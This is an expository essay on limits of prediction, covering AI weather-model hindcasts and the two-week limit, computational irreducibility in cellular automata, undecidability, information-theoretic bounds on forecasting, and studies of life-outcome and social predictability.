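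The researchers started GraphCast from the ERA5 state for a date in 2020 and compared the forecast with later ERA5 data. They calculated how a small change in each input number would alter the error, adjusted the inputs to reduce it, and reran the forecast, repeating these steps many times. They first fitted two days of weather, then lengthened the period by three days at a time. They did this for 732 starting times, two on each day of the year, fitting up to 14 days of weather. For 61 of these, they fitted up to 32 days.

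The adjustments cut the mean squared error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In the 61 longer runs, the anomaly correlation stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days and remained statistically significant to day 33. The adjustments were about as large as the typical errors in such starting states. On average, they strengthened the circulation that carries air up near the equator and down in the subtropics. Weather-balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak.

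Nobody could have issued these forecasts, because the method uses the weather of the following weeks to find the starting state for 1 March. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only to have proved that such starting states exist. But they think the most natural explanation is that the real atmosphere is predictable beyond 30 days at large scales, and that small-scale errors affect large-scale weather only weakly.

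A simple example shows why existence is weak evidence for this. Take the doubling map and add a small random kick ξ at each step:

$$y_{t+1} = 2y_t + \xi_t \bmod 1$$

Nobody can predict the kicks, so forecasts fail after a limited number of steps even for someone who knows *y*₀ exactly. Afterwards, though, someone who has recorded all the kicks can choose the starting state

$$x_0 = y_0 + \frac{\xi_0}{2} + \frac{\xi_1}{4} + \frac{\xi_2}{8} + \dots$$

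and run the ordinary map from there, without any kicks. The result never strays from the kicked sequence by more than the size of the largest kick, however long it runs. The later kicks are hidden in the finer digits of *x*₀. A deterministic model can therefore reproduce an unpredictable process for as long as one likes, provided that someone picks its starting state with hindsight.

Something similar may be happening in GraphCast. Vonich and Hakim had to use arithmetic with more digits to tune the starting state over periods longer than 14 days, because longer periods required ever finer adjustments. Their explanation may still be right, but the fit to later weather could come from either a more accurate starting state or one that encodes what happened next.

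If the adjustments correct real errors in ERA5, they should also help a different model. Vonich and Hakim tested this by putting all 732 adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, an AI model with another design. At four days, where the benefit peaked, the error fell by 21% on average, compared with 62% in GraphCast, and some forecasts got worse. Part of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather accepts only one of the two input states and uses a finer grid, but the researchers also conclude that the adjustments partly compensate for GraphCast's own faults. Their earlier study of a single heatwave in 2021 had found similar gains in both models, but this did not hold in the larger sample. The test is evidence that the adjustments correct some real errors in the starting state. It provides no evidence of skill at 30 days in a second model, because the researchers ran Pangu-Weather only for the 14-day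 period.

### AI models without the butterfly effect

GraphCast may also be unsuited to finding an intrinsic limit. In *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) shrank the differences between equally plausible starting states a thousandfold. In a physics-based model, these differences grew very fast at first, as they must if Lorenz's argument is right. In the AI model Pangu-Weather, they grew only slowly. Selz and Craig (2026) then tested several more AI models. Some again showed no fast growth and no sign of a fundamental limit, while others showed fast growth only because of numerical noise.

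AI weather models are still chaotic. Vonich and Hakim ran GraphCast from pairs of nearly identical states and found that the differences doubled about once a day. The models lack the extra rapid growth at small scales, which speeds up as the initial difference shrinks. Palmer's explanation is that real starting states are already so inaccurate at small scales that the errors there cannot grow further, so the effect never appears in an AI model's training data.

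In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a broader explanation by training networks to run the weather backwards. These networks had the same design and used the same data as a forecasting network, but with the inputs and outputs swapped, so they learned to derive yesterday's weather from today's. On ERA5, forecasts kept an anomaly correlation above 0.6 for 9.1 days, and these "backcasts" did so for 6.5 days into the past.

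It is surprising that backcasts work at all, because friction and mixing erase differences in the atmosphere, much as a cup of coffee at room temperature contains almost no trace of how hot it was an hour ago. A program that solves the physical equations backwards has to recreate those lost differences, and any small error grows rapidly until the calculation breaks down.

To find the cause, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that Lorenz devised as a simplified model of the atmosphere. Their version has 8 large, slow variables and 256 small, fast ones. They trained twelve networks of identical design, half to forecast and half to backcast. They gave some networks only the large variables and others all the variables, with a long, medium or short time step.

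The networks that were given only the large variables at the longest step behaved like AI weather models. They forecast well, backcast tolerably and showed no butterfly effect. In these coarse networks, the Lyapunov exponent for the large variables was about one-eighth of its value in the true system. In the networks that were given all the variables at the shortest step, small errors grew explosively, much as in the true equations, and the backcasts diverged. Although these networks were more faithful to the true equations, their forecast errors in the large variables were about seven times as large.

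Hassanzadeh and colleagues then tested Pangu-Weather, a working weather model made up of four separately trained networks with time steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Forecasters normally combine the networks, using the 24-hour one for as much of the forecast as possible, but the researchers ran each one alone. The 24-hour network's forecasts were skilful for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour network's for only 2.0 days. In the 1-hour network, tiny initial differences also grew quickly at small scales and spread to larger ones.

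Their explanation is coarse-graining, meaning that the training data for AI weather models leave out the fastest and smallest motions. A network can still learn the average effect of these motions on large-scale weather, but it doesn't have to represent each one, so it avoids the rapid error growth they cause. On this account, the same omission makes the forecasts accurate, makes backcasting possible and removes the butterfly effect. The explanation also fits the fact that the models without the butterfly effect all lose detail but don't share a particular network design.

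The Lorenz 96 experiments support this better than the Pangu-Weather ones do. The 1-hour network takes 48 steps to reach day two, while the 24-hour network takes two, and every step adds some model error. This extra error may explain part of the fall from 9.3 days to 2.0. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that the 1-hour network has the real butterfly effect. It generates small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains, and its early error growth is not necessarily fastest where rain is falling, whereas in physics-based models it is. The researchers also warn against treating physics-based models as the truth, because much of what meteorologists believe about error growth comes from simulations that have their own faults.

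*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, September 2026) extends the tests to models that produce many possible forecasts at once. The study used four such models, each producing 50 five-day forecasts from 26 June 2021. In all four, errors spread from smaller to larger scales, as they should. But the models poorly reproduced the fast early growth of errors at small scales. At widths of about 400 km, this failure was clearest in one model, NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components. The other three models' forecasts already differed so much at that scale at the start that they left little further growth to observe. Because the study also used only one starting date, it gives only modest support for a general claim about such models.

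### How firm the limit is

If AI models lack the small-scale error growth, their long-range predictability cannot show that the atmosphere has no limit. Vonich and Hakim reply that the missing growth may matter little for large-scale weather, in which case omitting it is justified. Durran and Gingrich (2014), in *Atmospheric predictability*, found that large-scale errors may often limit even local forecasts, without a cascade from the smallest eddies. This finding is consistent with Vonich and Hakim's reply, but it is also what one would expect while large-scale errors are still substantial. Lorenz's mechanism would become the main obstacle only after observations had improved a good deal.

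The evidence for an intrinsic limit also has a weakness, because it comes from models. Žagar and Szunyogh criticised the methods of Zhang and colleagues, partly for model error. Sun et al. (2020), in *Reply to "Comments on 'What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?'"*, answered that model error does not apply to an intrinsic limit, which by definition assumes a perfect model. That is correct, but the estimated number of days still depends on whether errors grow in the model as they do in the real atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models could change their estimate, and think finer detail would more likely shorten the horizon. Other simulations that Vonich and Hakim cite give limits of 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics.

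Two weeks is therefore a reasonable estimate of how far ahead the detailed day-to-day weather of the middle latitudes can be predicted, though it could be off by several days. Buizza and Leutbecher found that forecasts of probabilities and averages remain useful for longer. The scaling argument and the agreement among physics-based models make it likely that some limit exists, though nobody has proved it. The hindsight experiments make a limit less certain but don't disprove it. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* only that predictability beyond two weeks can arise "within AI models" when researchers optimise the starting state. A method that found such states from observations available at the time, and then correctly forecast individual weather systems 25 days ahead, would be strong evidence against the two-week limit.

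Forecasting centres are still too far from the limit for the dispute to affect their work. Zhang and colleagues estimate that cutting the error in today's starting states by 20% would extend useful forecasts by about a day, halving it would add two days, and reducing it tenfold would add as many as five.

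## Processes that cannot be predicted faster than they run

A forecaster who knows a system's laws and its exact present state still has to calculate what happens next. For some systems, a formula gives the state at any future time almost at once, but for others the only known method is to work through every step, which takes about as many steps as the process itself. Cellular automata show the difference clearly because their laws are very short and a forecaster can know their starting state exactly.

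### A shortcut for rule 90

An elementary cellular automaton is an endless row of cells, each either live (1) or dead (0). All the cells update together at every step, and each cell's new state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight combinations, and a rule assigns a new state to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them by listing the eight new states, from combination 111 down to 000, and reading the list as a binary number.

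The list for rule 90 is 01011010. Under this rule, a cell is live at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is live now. Starting from a single live cell, the rule produces a regular pattern of nested triangles. The pattern gets wider at each step, so simulating a million steps means updating about a trillion cells. But a forecaster can work out the state of one cell in the millionth row without simulating the rows before it.

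Each live cell sends a copy of itself one place to the left and one to the right, and two copies that arrive at the same cell cancel out. A cell is therefore live if an odd number of routes lead to it from the starting cell. A route of *t* steps, of which *k* go to the right, ends 2*k* − *t* places to the right of the centre. The number of such routes is

$$\binom{t}{k} = \frac{t!}{k!\,(t-k)!}$$

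A nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas implies that this number is odd exactly when, in binary, *t* has a 1 in every place where *k* has a 1.

One million has 20 binary digits: 11110100001001000000. The cell 48,576 places to the right of the centre has *k* = 524,288, which in binary is a 1 followed by 19 zeros. One million also starts with a 1, so this cell is live. The centre cell has *k* = 500,000, or 01111010000100100000. Its fifth digit is a 1 where one million has a 0, so the centre cell is dead. Finding a cell's state this way takes 20 digit comparisons instead of about a trillion updates.

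### Rule 30 and Wolfram's claim

Rule 30 is almost as simple. If a cell and its right neighbour are both dead, the cell takes its left neighbour's state. Otherwise it takes the opposite of that state. Starting from a single live cell, this produces a pattern that looks largely random. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten, 2011) notes that nobody knows a shortcut for finding the state of any chosen cell.

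Wolfram (1985) called a process computationally irreducible if no computation can find its later states in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, he suggested that most physical processes may be irreducible. He treated a physical process as a computation and argued that predicting it in fewer steps requires a more sophisticated computation than the process itself performs. But some physical systems can act as universal computers, able to carry out any computation that another computer can when given a suitable starting state. Wolfram expected that no physical device could do more than that. If so, a forecaster's computer would have no advantage over such a system and would generally have to follow it step by step.

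Wolfram presented the idea that irreducibility is common as a thesis, not a result. He knew of ways to build universal computers out of colliding spheres or chemical reactions, but described the constructions as "arcane". His argument relies on universality, which implies only that no general method can shorten everything a system might compute, so a particular computation may still be easy to shorten. For example, a forecaster can replace a program that adds 7 to itself a million times with one multiplication.

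### A formal definition

The simplest definition of irreducibility is that the only way to find state *n* is to compute all the states before it. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) explain why this is too strict. Suppose a program calculates rule 30 but stores the last cell of every row reversed, then corrects that cell in the final row. It never produces the true earlier rows, so rule 30 would be reducible by the simple definition, even though the program skips no steps.

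A definition of irreducibility based only on speed would leave out the idea that a forecaster has to pass through the intermediate states. Comparing speeds is also tricky, because for any single *n* the fastest program just prints the stored answer, and by a standard theorem a program can be made faster by almost any constant factor. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore consider only programs that work for every *n*, and ignore constant factors.

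They begin with the fastest program that writes out the rows in order, and call its running time *T*(*n*). Another program counts as an approximation of it if it writes intermediate results *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on in the same order, and a single conversion program can turn each *r*ᵢ into the true row *i* in a time *F*(*i*). The conversion must take much less time than the average row, so that

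$$\frac{F(n)}{T(n)/n} \to 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

An automaton is computationally irreducible if every program that computes row *n*, for all *n*, is an approximation in this sense. The program with the reversed cells is such an approximation because correcting a single cell takes almost no time.

Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if an automaton is irreducible, no program can compute its rows faster than the best row-by-row program by more than a constant factor. Any program that did would have to be an approximation, meaning that each stage produces a result that can quickly be converted into the true row. Adding this conversion at every stage would give a program that writes out all the true rows in negligibly more time. That program would be faster than the fastest row-by-row program, which is a contradiction.

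The theorem does not prove that any actual process is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye list candidates, including rule 30, rule 110, the *n*th prime number and the powers of 2 written in decimal. The powers of 2 now look like a poor candidate. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (Zwirn, 2013) points out that a program can skip many of the lower powers of 3 by computing 3²ⁿ as 3ⁿ × 3ⁿ, and the same trick works for 2. In *Explaining Emergence* (2023), Zwirn wrote that it was still an open problem to prove that any irreducible function exists.

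### No known shortcut

People often call a process such as rule 30 irreducible when they mean only that nobody has found a shortcut. Zenil and colleagues think Wolfram's principle can be read this way, as a statement about human knowledge.

Researchers have looked experimentally for shortcuts that predict a computation's output without running it to the end. They ran millions of very small computing machines on 21 inputs each, stopped each run after 1,000 steps, and had a pattern-finding program guess the missing outputs. When one machine gave 3, 6, 9, 12, a blank and then 18, the program filled in 15 without waiting for the machine to finish. Such a success can reveal a shortcut, but a failure doesn't prove that none exists.

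### No large shortcut in the worst case

The evidence is stronger for rule 110. Neary and Woods (2006) proved in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* that predicting it is P-complete. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can easily be translated into it. A very fast method for predicting rule 110 would therefore give a very fast method for solving every problem in P.

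"Very fast" here means fast when many processors work at once. Under rule 90, a million processors could find the value of any cell after a million steps, from any starting row, in about 20 rounds. Each would use the digit comparison to check whether one starting cell matters, then they would combine their results in pairs, halving the number of results each round. Computer scientists widely believe that some problems in P don't allow this kind of speed-up, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no comparably fast method can predict rule 110 from every starting row.

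Even then, a smaller speedup might be possible. P-completeness does not rule out a method whose number of rounds grows with the square root of the number of steps. Such a method would take about a thousand rounds to predict a million steps.

Matthew Cook proved that rule 110 is universal, but in the earlier constructions, running a computation on the rule took exponentially more steps than the computation itself. A shortcut for predicting rule 110 might only have cancelled that slowdown, so Cook's proof did not show that the rule is hard to predict. Neary and Woods later showed that rule 110 can run any computation with only a polynomial slowdown, so a large enough shortcut for the rule would also be a shortcut for ordinary computations.

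### Questions that no algorithm can answer

For some questions about the long run, no general method exists, however much time the forecaster has. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever halt. *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (Moore, 1990) extended this result to the motion of a single particle.

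Moore's particle bounces between a finite number of curved mirrors and repeatedly crosses a flat surface. The digits of the crossing point's coordinates act as a computer's memory. Between crossings, the mirrors change a few digits and shift the whole sequence left or right, which is enough to reproduce any computer program. The program halts when the particle crosses the surface within a certain region. An algorithm that could decide, for every starting point, whether the particle ever enters that region would solve Turing's halting problem, so no such algorithm exists, even for a forecaster who knows the starting point exactly. Moore also showed that no algorithm can decide in general whether the particle's path repeats, or even whether the system is chaotic.

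Undecidability applies to questions without a time limit, since anyone can find where the particle is after a million crossings by simulating them. People can also still answer an undecidable question in particular cases. Moore gives the example of a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and halts if it finds one. No simulation could have shown that this program runs for ever, but Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in the 1990s did.

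Quanta Magazine (2025) reports that physicists are connecting undecidable problems with a growing number of physical systems. According to Wolfram, undecidability arises in idealised limits such as infinite time, volume or precision. Moore's particle needs infinite precision because its position stores an unlimited number of digits. An automaton with finitely many cells must eventually repeat a state, so a long enough simulation always shows its long-term behaviour. This may not help in practice, because 300 cells have 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

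### How irreducibility differs from chaos

The doubling map is chaotic, yet it has a simple formula. The state after *n* steps is 2ⁿ*x*₀ with the whole part dropped. The fish-pond law of Frigg and colleagues has a formula too. If *r*₀ = sin²θ, then

$$r_t = \sin^2(2^t\theta)$$

In both cases the calculation is easy, and forecasts fail because nobody can measure the starting state precisely enough.

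In rule 110, the starting row determines every later row, but a forecaster who knows that row exactly may still have to compute every step to find out what happens. Simulating the rule for twice as long from a small starting pattern takes up to four times as many cell updates. More computing power would help with this, but more data would not. Forecasts of the doubling map, by contrast, are limited by data rather than computing power.

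A system can have either property without the other. In Moore's systems, the long-run questions are undecidable, but nearby starting points typically separate more slowly than exponentially, so the rapid error growth of chaos is absent. The fish-pond law may have both properties when a computer rounds the result to a fixed number of digits at every step, a case Zwirn and Delahaye include among their candidates for irreducibility. The rounding makes the sine formula inexact, and chaos magnifies the difference until the formula no longer gives the computer's answer.

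### Predictable behaviour at larger scales

Forecasters rarely need to know the state of every cell. In 2004 Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested whether coarse-graining makes complex automata predictable. They grouped the cells into blocks of *N*, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked at the result only at every *N*th step. They then searched for a new rule *B* that the coarse cells follow exactly. If *A* is the original rule and *P* is the replacement of blocks by single cells, this requires

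$$P\!\left(A^{Nt}a\right) = B^{t}P(a)$$

for every starting row *a* and any number of coarse steps *t*. Running the old rule and then simplifying must give the same result as simplifying first and running the new rule.

Rule 146, for example, produces a pattern that looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and counted a group as live only if all three cells were live. The groups then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays live only if it and both its neighbours are live. A solid block therefore loses one group from each end at every coarse step, which covers three steps of rule 146. A forecaster can tell at once that a solid block of 90 live cells, or 30 whole groups, will be gone after 45 steps of rule 146, without knowing the fine pattern around it. Changes that leave a group partly live can alter the fine pattern over an ever wider area, but they never alter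 the coarse one.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 elementary rules, but not of the other 16, which include rule 30. They could not say whether those 16 have no coarse version or whether their search was too limited. *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) uses a faster method to search for cases where one elementary rule is a coarse version of another. Song and Grochow extended this search from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven and found 56 new cases, but they could not prove that there are no more.

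The only simple coarse version of rule 110 that Israeli and Goldenfeld found was rule 0, under which every cell dies immediately. It works because rule 110 never produces the sequence 01010, which can appear only in the starting row. A forecaster who uses this version learns only that 01010 won't appear later. Their other coarse versions of rule 110 only merge blocks whose differences don't matter in the long run, so the behaviour is as complex as before. The result is therefore weaker than some accounts suggest. *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), for example, describes the coarse version as "a much simpler predictable system".

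Israeli and Goldenfeld also built an automaton in which each cell holds a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are predictable even though the whole system is not. This proves that a system can have a useful predictable part even when its fine detail is hard to predict, but the example is artificial because the letters and digits never affect each other. Israeli and Goldenfeld call rule 110 irreducible because it is universal, but universality is a weaker standard than the one Zwirn and Delahaye use.

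Israeli and Goldenfeld argued in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) that almost every automaton has a coarse version if the blocks are large enough. Even if they are right, the coarse version may not contain what a planner needs to know. It does in one of their examples, rule 184, where a live cell behaves like a car that moves forward whenever the space ahead is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs gives three states, which correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. Someone planning a journey can use this to find where the jams will be without following individual cars.

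### Faster computers

Irreducibility limits how few steps a calculation can take, but a forecaster can still get the answer in time if a computer runs those steps faster than the process does. If a row of a million cells follows rule 110 at one step per second, a computer that updates a billion cells per second can simulate 1,000 steps per second. An hour of computing then gives a forecast about six weeks ahead, without any shortcut.

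Predicting a process by simulating each part works best when the process is slow and has few parts. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, where each of some 10²⁵ molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Each molecule collides billions of times a second, so a supercomputer that handled 10¹⁸ collisions per second would need roughly a billion years to simulate one second of the air's motion. But a thermometer and a few simple equations are enough to forecast the room's temperature.

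Zwirn imagines beings who could simulate thousands of steps of an automaton in their heads almost instantly. Much of what surprises us would not surprise them, but if their abilities were finite, there would still be longer processes they could not predict. They would foresee more of an irreducible process than we do because they compute faster, but they would still have to compute each step.

### Easy cases and unproved ones

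P-completeness and undecidability results apply to methods that must handle every possible starting state. Many starting states are easy to predict. Under rule 110, for example, a row of dead cells stays dead for ever. Running a computation on rule 110 takes a carefully designed starting row, and the difficulty of predicting those rows does not show that a typical row is hard to predict. These results also do not settle questions about a single starting state. Zenil and colleagues explain that complexity classes describe how running time grows with the input, so they do not apply to one fixed start such as rule 30's single live cell.

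A process can also look irreducible for a long time and then become simple. Langton's ant is a simulated ant on a grid of black and white squares. At each step, it turns one way on a white square or the other way on a black one, changes the square's colour and moves forward. On a grid that starts out all white, its path looks random for about 10,000 steps. It then repeats a pattern of 104 steps that carries it away in a straight line. Zwirn names the ant as a candidate for irreducibility, but it does not qualify from this starting state because a short calculation gives its position at step one billion.

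Researchers sometimes find shortcuts where none was obvious. Neary and Woods cite a 1998 paper in which Moore predicted some complicated automata quickly by breaking them into simpler ones. The way a process is described can also hide a shortcut. Zwirn reports that Reisinger and colleagues rewrote a game with easily predictable rules in an equivalent form that seemed irreducible. A process that appears to need every step may therefore turn out to be simple when someone finds better variables.

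Claims about natural and social systems are less certain still. In a passage on human thought published by Wolfram Science, Wolfram writes only that he suspects the underlying computation is often irreducible. Nobody has proved this for any particular brain, ecosystem or economy. A proof would require an exact rule for the system and an argument that no shortcut exists. Mathematicians have not proved irreducibility even for Rule 30, which has an exact rule of eight binary digits and starts from one live cell.

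## What missing information costs any forecaster

Predicting rule 30 can take a lot of calculation, but the starting row contains all the information the forecaster needs. Often, though, the available observations lack information that a forecast requires, and calculation can't replace it.

### The lowest possible error

Suppose someone rolls two dice, covers one with a cup and asks a forecaster to predict the total. If the visible die shows 4, the total is equally likely to be any number from 5 to 10. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of these, 7.5. Whatever the visible die shows, the best prediction is that number plus 3.5.

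A forecaster who sees neither die should predict 7, and the mean squared error is then 5.83, which is the variance of the total. Each die contributes half of it, so seeing one die halves the error to 2.92. Statisticians often express this as R², the share of the variance that a forecast explains:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the forecast}}{\text{variance of the outcome}}$$

R² is a skill score whose baseline is to predict the average every time. With one die hidden, no method can do better than 0.5. The same limit applies whenever an outcome is the sum of an observed part *A* and an unobserved part *B* that are independent and have equal variance, because

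$$R^2_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(B)}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

The Bayes error is the lowest expected error that any method can reach from a given set of observations. For the dice it is 2.92. It would be lower if the two dice tended to land alike, because the visible one would then help predict the hidden one.

The value of an observation also depends on how the forecast is scored. Seeing one of the two dice halves a forecaster's average squared error but doesn't make her more likely to guess the exact total. If she sees neither die and guesses 7, she is right one time in six. If she sees that one die is a 4, she is still right one time in six, whichever total from 5 to 10 she picks.

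### What thinking cannot add

Entropy measures uncertainty without relying on a particular error score. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The total of two dice has an entropy of 3.27 bits. Once one die is visible, 2.58 bits remain, the entropy of a single die. The average reduction, here 0.69 bits, is the mutual information between the observation *X* and the outcome *Y*:

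$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Now let *Z* be anything the forecaster works out from *X*, such as a summary, the output of a model or the conclusion of a year's reasoning. The data-processing inequality states that

$$I(Z;Y) \le I(X;Y)$$

If a friend looks at the visible die and reports only whether it is high (4 to 6) or low (1 to 3), the report gives 0.38 bits of information about the total. No analysis of the report can recover the other 0.31 bits that the die itself would give, because reasoning can only extract information about the future that the observations already contain.

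The observations in this inequality include everything the forecaster has learned. A doctor and a patient looking at the same X-ray have different information, because the doctor has seen thousands of others. The inequality sets only a maximum. A forecaster who can't finish the calculation in time, as may happen with rule 110, will extract far less. A more intelligent forecaster can therefore do much better with the same data if earlier forecasters left information unused.

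### The 93% bound on human movement

Fano's inequality converts entropy into a maximum hit rate. Suppose a forecaster names one of *N* places where a person might be next, and is right with probability Π. Finding out whether the guess was right resolves *H*(Π) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. If the guess was wrong, *N* − 1 places remain, which leaves at most log₂(*N* − 1) bits. The person's entropy *S* cannot exceed the average total of these amounts. *Real Entropy Can Also Predict Daily Voice Traffic for Wireless Network Users* (2020) gives the resulting limit as

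$$S = H(\Pi^{\max}) + (1-\Pi^{\max})\log_2(N-1)$$

In 2010, Chaoming Song and colleagues used the location records of mobile phone users to study how predictable people's movements are. They found that predictability could be as high as 93%, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025). For someone who visits 50 places, that upper limit corresponds to about 0.76 bits of uncertainty about the next place, compared with 5.64 bits if all 50 were equally likely.

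The 93% limit depends on how the records divide up space and time. They locate a phone only by the tower it uses, and one tower's area may contain a person's home, office and gym. Smaller areas would mean more places to choose between and would usually reduce the limit. Shorter time steps raise it. If someone moves eight times a day, at unpredictable times and to unpredictable places, a forecaster who always answers "the same place as last time" is right on at least 16 of 24 hourly checks. If the checks come every minute, she is right on at least 1,432 of 1,440, or 99.4%, although she knows no more about where the person will go next.

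The figures vary across datasets. *Non-Markovian Character in Human Mobility* (2014) reports average bounds of 94% for online movements and 97% for offline ones, and *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* (2021) finds clear differences among three datasets.

The estimated bound can also be too low or too high. Song and colleagues estimated entropy from how far a compression algorithm could shorten each person's record. *Ineffectiveness of Dictionary Coding to Infer Predictability Limits of Human Mobility* (2018) points out that this usually overestimates the entropy, especially for short records, so the calculated bound is too low and a good forecaster might beat it. Fano's inequality can also give a bound that is far too high. If a person has 50 regular places but always chooses between two equally likely ones, the uncertainty is one bit and the formula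 allows a hit rate of 90%, although nobody could do better than 50%. The bound also applies only to forecasters who know nothing except the person's past locations, so someone who can read the person's diary may do better.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Predicting a person's circumstances years ahead is much harder than predicting their next location. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, describe a contest in which 160 teams tried to do it with the same data, taken from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams received 12,942 variables on 4,242 families, collected through interviews, tests and home visits between the child's birth and age nine, although nearly three-quarters of the entries were blank. They also received six outcomes at age 15 for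 half of the families. The organisers scored their predictions on families whose outcomes no team had seen.

The best R² was about 0.2 for the child's school grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay for food or rent. It was about 0.05 for each of the other four outcomes: the child's grit, eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken job training. On the 1-to-4 grade scale, the best entry had a typical error of about 0.59, compared with 0.65 from predicting the average for every child.

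The organisers compared these entries with a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and better than many of the others. Some entries fitted the families in their training data almost perfectly but predicted outcomes for new families no better than guessing the average would have.

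A low R² can understate the usefulness of a forecast when the event is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that 6% of the training families had been evicted, while 21% of caregivers had been laid off, which makes the scores for the two outcomes hard to compare. Suppose a model identifies the tenth of families whose risk of eviction is 30%, while the risk for everyone else is 3.3%. Its R² is only 0.11, but a housing charity with limited funds would find it very useful. The best eviction forecasts in the Challenge had an R² of about half that.

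The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and they all made large errors on the same families. This suggests that the methods had found most of what they could in these data, but it doesn't explain why there was so little to find. Garip (2020), in *What failure to predict life outcomes can teach us*, considers whether the surveys missed important parts of people's lives, the dataset was too small for machine learning, or lives are too idiosyncratic to predict well. Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, told Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020) that it was too early to know whether luck or missing variables was responsible.

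### Interviews with the families

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out why the grade forecasts had failed. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big] = E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big] + E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

Here *X* is what the records contain, *Y* is the outcome and *f̂*(*X*) is the prediction. The first part, irreducible error or Bayes error, is the spread of outcomes among people with identical records. The second part, learning error, comes from the forecaster misjudging the average outcome for those people.

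The researchers deliberately included many children whose grades were far from the best model's prediction. The model predicted a grade average of 3.15 for a boy they call Charles, but he reported 1.75. That term he had attended online school from the basement, where he played video games. A girl they call Bella began to struggle after her father died and her mother became depressed. These events happened after the records ended at age nine, so no survey up to that age could have included them.

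The survey had missed other relevant facts that existed by then, or recorded them too coarsely. Lola did better than predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. When she was young, an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, and her grandparents had given her an address that qualified her for a better school. Hennessey had said in the survey that she felt "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options, but in the interview she described physical fights and being thrown out of the house. The model predicted 2.71 for her, and she reported 1.25.

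Learning error was also hard to avoid. Even if an expert could cut the variables to 1,000 and allow only pairs of them to interact, a model would have to estimate 500,500 numbers from training data with grades for only 1,165 children. Data on more families would reduce learning error but leave irreducible error unchanged. Recording more about each family would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more to estimate from the same number of cases.

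The interviews can't show how much of the error came from each source. Most lives include a bereavement, a helpful neighbour or a bad term, and someone looking back can find a plausible cause for almost any result. The researchers guarded against this by not telling the lead interviewer the child's grades or the prediction, and by including some children whom the model had predicted well. But the size of the irreducible part of the error is still unknown, so the best score of 0.19 for grades could be close to the maximum for these records or far below it.

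### Running the same world more than once

A direct way to measure irreducible error is to compare many cases that look identical to the forecaster. No two families match on thousands of variables, but an experiment can create cases that do. In 2006 Salganik, Dodds and Watts did this with Music Lab, a website where visitors could listen to unfamiliar songs and download them. They randomly assigned visitors to separate "worlds" and showed them how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

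Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, yet different songs became popular. Quality still mattered, because the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. But a forecaster who knew only the songs and the audience's general tastes would have had to make the same prediction for every world, and it could not have been right for all of them. The missing information was which visitors would come to each world, in what order, and what the first few would choose.

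Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) looked for a similar limit on Twitter in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. They tried to predict how many times users would share each of 852 million posts containing links from February 2015, using only information available beforehand. The link's content and past success together explained less than 5% of the variance. Basic facts about the person posting, such as the number of followers, explained almost 20%. Adding how widely that person's earlier posts had spread raised the figure to 42%, or 48% for posts with complete information. That variable alone predicted sharing almost as well as all the others combined.

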